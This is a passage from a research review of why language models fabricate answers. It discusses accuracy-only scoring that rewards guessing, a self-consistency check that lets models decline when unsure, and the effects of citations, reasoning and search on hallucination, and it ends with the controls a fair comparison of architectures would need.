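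The researchers tested a simple safeguard on four models to show how scoring affects the choice of method. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer otherwise. The table shows the results when the question mentioned no penalty. The share of wrong answers is the published score without a penalty minus the published score with a penalty of 1.

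| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but one who subtracts wrong answers from right ones would adopt it in every case.

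When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every score. The gain in accuracy with no penalty came from a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined. Stating the penalty alone did not make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

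Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how much a wrong answer would harm them, so ordinary questions, which leave this out, are more realistic. It is also unclear how much fabrication the scoring causes. GPT-5-mini declined most questions even though accuracy tests penalise this, so developers can evidently resist the incentive to make models guess.

Naboulsi looked for evidence that training creates a related incentive by rewarding answers that look well sourced. He predicted that, if it does, post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest. The predicted pattern did not appear, but the study had only a 73% chance of detecting it with twelve models and 83% with fifteen. He concludes "possibly, but not proven", because models that simply follow instructions would also supply citations when asked. Settling the question would require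 changing the reward during training.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* proposes measuring calibration routinely. But good calibration alone does not prevent fabrication. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it reports 0% confidence each time.

### Reasoning and search

Reasoning can reduce fabrication. According to OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. Writing out reasoning also helped models recall stored facts in experiments by Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues. Yet o4-mini, also a reasoning model, answered 77% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly.

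Released models differ in many ways, so that result does not show that training for reasoning damages factual reliability. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 58 sources for evidence that gains in reasoning come with losses in factual reliability. They looked for a comparison that changed only one thing, used the same questions and graders, and found that reasoning improved and factual reliability fell by more than margins set in advance. None of the sources met these conditions. Yu and colleagues stress that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning is harmless.

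Search addresses missing facts more directly, because it can put a rare fact into the prompt. It cannot find a birthday that nobody has published, and if the search fails, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess. It also may not help with counting letters, or with questions like the one about Fermi and Einstein, where the model already has the facts. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before answering. Such errors can come from retrieving the wrong case or misreading the right one, which experiments on recalling birthdays do not measure.

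### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Comparing architectures on arbitrary facts requires control over at least six things.

| Hold fixed | What could otherwise explain a difference |
|---|---|
| Training facts and their frequencies | One model saw more facts, or saw the rare ones more often |
| Tokens | A context of two tokens covers two words for one model and part of a name for another |
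| Exposures | One model passed through the text more often |
| Bits of storage | One model had more room for facts |
| Decoding | One model sampled at random while the other always chose the likeliest token |
| Option to abstain | Only one model had learned to answer "I don't know" |

Some of these conditions conflict. An n-gram table has exact counts after one pass through the text, while Allen-Zhu and Li's transformers needed hundreds of exposures to fill their capacity. If each model got one pass, the transformer would perform worse than it could, but a thousand passes would no longer match ordinary pretraining, so a study would have to report results for both settings.

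Storage is also hard to match. At 20 bytes per token, a 5-gram table for a million tokens takes up 160 million bits. A network with 10 million 16-bit parameters takes up the same space, but at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter it holds only about 20 million bits of facts. The researchers would have to decide whether to match file size or the amount a model can recall, and their choice could change which model performs better.

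A comparison of abstention should use training text with the same share of "I don't know" answers for every model. Even a bigram model can learn to produce "I don't know" from such text, but when the name is outside its context, it cannot limit that answer to the names that call for it.

### What carries over to larger models

The direction of an effect is the part most likely to carry over from small base models to deployed systems. Fabrication rose with the monofact rate in bigram models and small transformers, and large models make more errors about obscure subjects. An assistant should therefore also be less reliable about rare facts when it does answer. But the direction can reverse if the effect depends on how a model responds to its prompt. Asking for citations lowered fabrication in Naboulsi's three original base models and raised it in post-trained ones.

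The size of an effect in a small base model is a poor guide to its size in a deployed system. Adding one instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers from 21% to 77% without changing its parameters, so no fabrication rate measured in a bigram model or a small transformer could have predicted both figures.

Remedies are the least certain to carry over from small base models to deployed systems. Repeating facts late in training had opposite effects in T5 and GPT-2, and the effectiveness of checking whether two answers agree also depends on post-training. If a calibrated base model gives every date a probability of 1/365 for a stranger's birthday, two answers agree on average only once in 365 attempts, so the check catches nearly every fabrication. In the post-trained models that Huang and colleagues tested, repeated sampling produced the same false answer for 68% of confident errors,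 so the check would not expose them. Kalai and colleagues found that the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only a third from Claude Opus 4.5.
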